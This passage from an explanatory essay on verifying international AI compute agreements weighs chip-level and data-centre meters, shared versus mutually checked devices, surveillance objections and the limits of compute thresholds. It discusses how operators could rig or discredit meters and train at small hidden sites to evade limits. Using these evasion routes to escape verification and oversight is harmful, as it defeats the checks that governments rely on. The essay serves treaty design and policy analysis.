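Kimpson and colleagues explain that external sensors appeal to the verifier because they bypass the operator's chips and software. But if the verifier supplies the sensor, the operator has to trust that it collects no more than the two sides agreed. A simple sensor is easier to trust. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped to a single chip took 10 million readings a second, whereas a meter on a whole data centre might detect training with only two a second. A meter that slow is far less likely to pick up details of the computation.

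A meter inside the chip would be harder for both sides to check. Ansari compares three designs. The first spreads thousands of small security circuits over the chip, which provides many backups but leaves each circuit physically exposed. The second puts a single supervising processor in a sealed enclosure. This processor is easier to protect, but one successful attack defeats it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The third and cheapest design uses counters that chips already have. Ansari suggests using the counters where operators cooperate and the sealed processor where the verifier needs more assurance.

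Rivals can share a device in two broad ways. They can examine it together until both trust it, as Baker and colleagues propose for network taps and sensors. Or each side can use its own device to check the other's, as in the gateway Cankaya and colleagues designed.

| | Both sides trust one device | Each side checks the other's |
|---|---|---|
| What each side has to believe | The joint examination found every hidden flaw | Its own device is sound |
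| Effect of one hidden flaw | Whoever knows of it can exploit it against the other | The other side's device may expose the false result |
| When results differ | There is only one result | The parties need a rule for deciding which is right |
| Main cost | A long examination before use | Duplicate equipment |

Mutual checking seems the better starting point for rivals who expect sabotage, since neither has to believe the other's assurances, but it is less suited to settling disputes. If the operator's meter shows 10 megawatts and the verifier's shows 10.6, a third party can't tell whether a fault or a lie caused the difference. A dishonest operator could create such disagreements to discredit the system.

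The two sides could reduce that risk with random selection. The verifier might bring ten identical meters and let the operator choose one to install and take the other nine apart. If the verifier had rigged only one, there would be a 90% chance that it was among the nine. Rigging all ten would work only if the operator couldn't recognise the flaw when inspecting the nine. Such inspection is practical for power meters but much harder for AI chips, which contain billions of circuits.

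A neutral body could also own and guard the equipment. Coe and Vaynman note that this works only if both sides trust the body to be able and willing to do its job. Iraq had reason to distrust inspectors, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams there and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

Trustworthy devices aren't enough if the data they rely on are false. Kimpson likens the recordings of permitted work to the sample warhead that inspectors compare others with in some methods of nuclear verification. The hard part is showing that the sample is genuine.

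### Surveillance or ordinary industrial regulation

Verification would give officials new information about an important industry, and perhaps the power to stop it. Critics of Plan A called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon", according to an Astral Codex Ten post replying to them.

Baker and colleagues, who support verification, warn that without restraint it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation, and concentrate information and power. Fist and colleagues also want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. They still recommend developing verification technology now, so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements later.

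Astral Codex Ten replies that governments already regulate other products similarly. In the United States, factories that make addictive medicines such as Xanax, and the pharmacies that buy from them, have to register and accept inspections. Pharmacies also enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The rules cause paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and few people would say they live in a police state because of these rules. The post estimates that chip rules would make the AI chip industry one of the most annoying to work in and raise prices by perhaps a few percent.

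The chip rules would be less intrusive than the medicine rules in one respect, because they would not cover ordinary consumers. An advanced AI chip costs around $40,000, so phones do not contain them. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, and nobody could organise that in secret. If production of consumer devices were heading for about twice its current level, Plan A might favour limiting production or using chips that cannot train AI.

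The comparison is convincing for registration and inspections, but less so for some of Plan A's other powers. Drug regulators cannot remotely disable Xanax, whereas Plan A would eventually let either of two governments halt the chips. After 2030, it would also ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that this is a real loss of freedom.

A scheme can verify compute without those powers, and Baker and colleagues would limit theirs to operations that use thousands of AI chips for months. The surveillance objection is therefore weak against a scheme that only counts and inspects large clusters. It is stronger if the system can also halt the chips, or if the compute limit is so low that inspectors have to search small sites.

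### Whether compute still says enough about capability

Verifying training compute makes sense only if compute is a reasonable guide to what an AI system can do. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, rejects the comparison with arms control altogether. It argues that arms control counts weapons and caps their number, while AI is a general-purpose capability. In its view, countries compete over inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy, and arms control was never designed to limit that kind of competition.

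Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study a similar difficulty with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Daley draws on their work to compare missile silos, which outsiders can see and recognise, with biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI computing between the two, because a large cluster is as visible as a silo but, like the tank, can do many kinds of work.

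Ansari objects on more technical grounds that a compute threshold rests on three assumptions: someone can measure or reliably report compute, the threshold separates risky models from safer ones, and it will keep doing so as the technology advances. Verification can help only with the first. The compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many models that are no longer exceptional. Better training methods cause the opposite error by letting developers build a more capable model without crossing the threshold.

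Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a run at the treaty limit of 2 × 10^25 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations today. To keep the same capability out of reach, the parties would have to lower the limit to 2.5 × 10^24. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could then reach the limit in 72 days instead of 19 months.

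Models can also improve without another training run, for instance by doing more computation before they answer. A limit on training compute would not cover this, so the treaty would need a different rule. The same power meters and operation counters could still help, because they respond to any work the chips do.

Daley defends compute as a temporary measure, partly because a large training run leaves evidence before the model is finished. Help Net Security points out that looking at a finished model's weights and code does not show how it will behave.

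That is a good argument for using compute to decide which runs deserve attention, but a weaker one for a fixed limit meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for many years. The parties could review the limit regularly, though each reduction would worsen the problem of finding small hidden sites.
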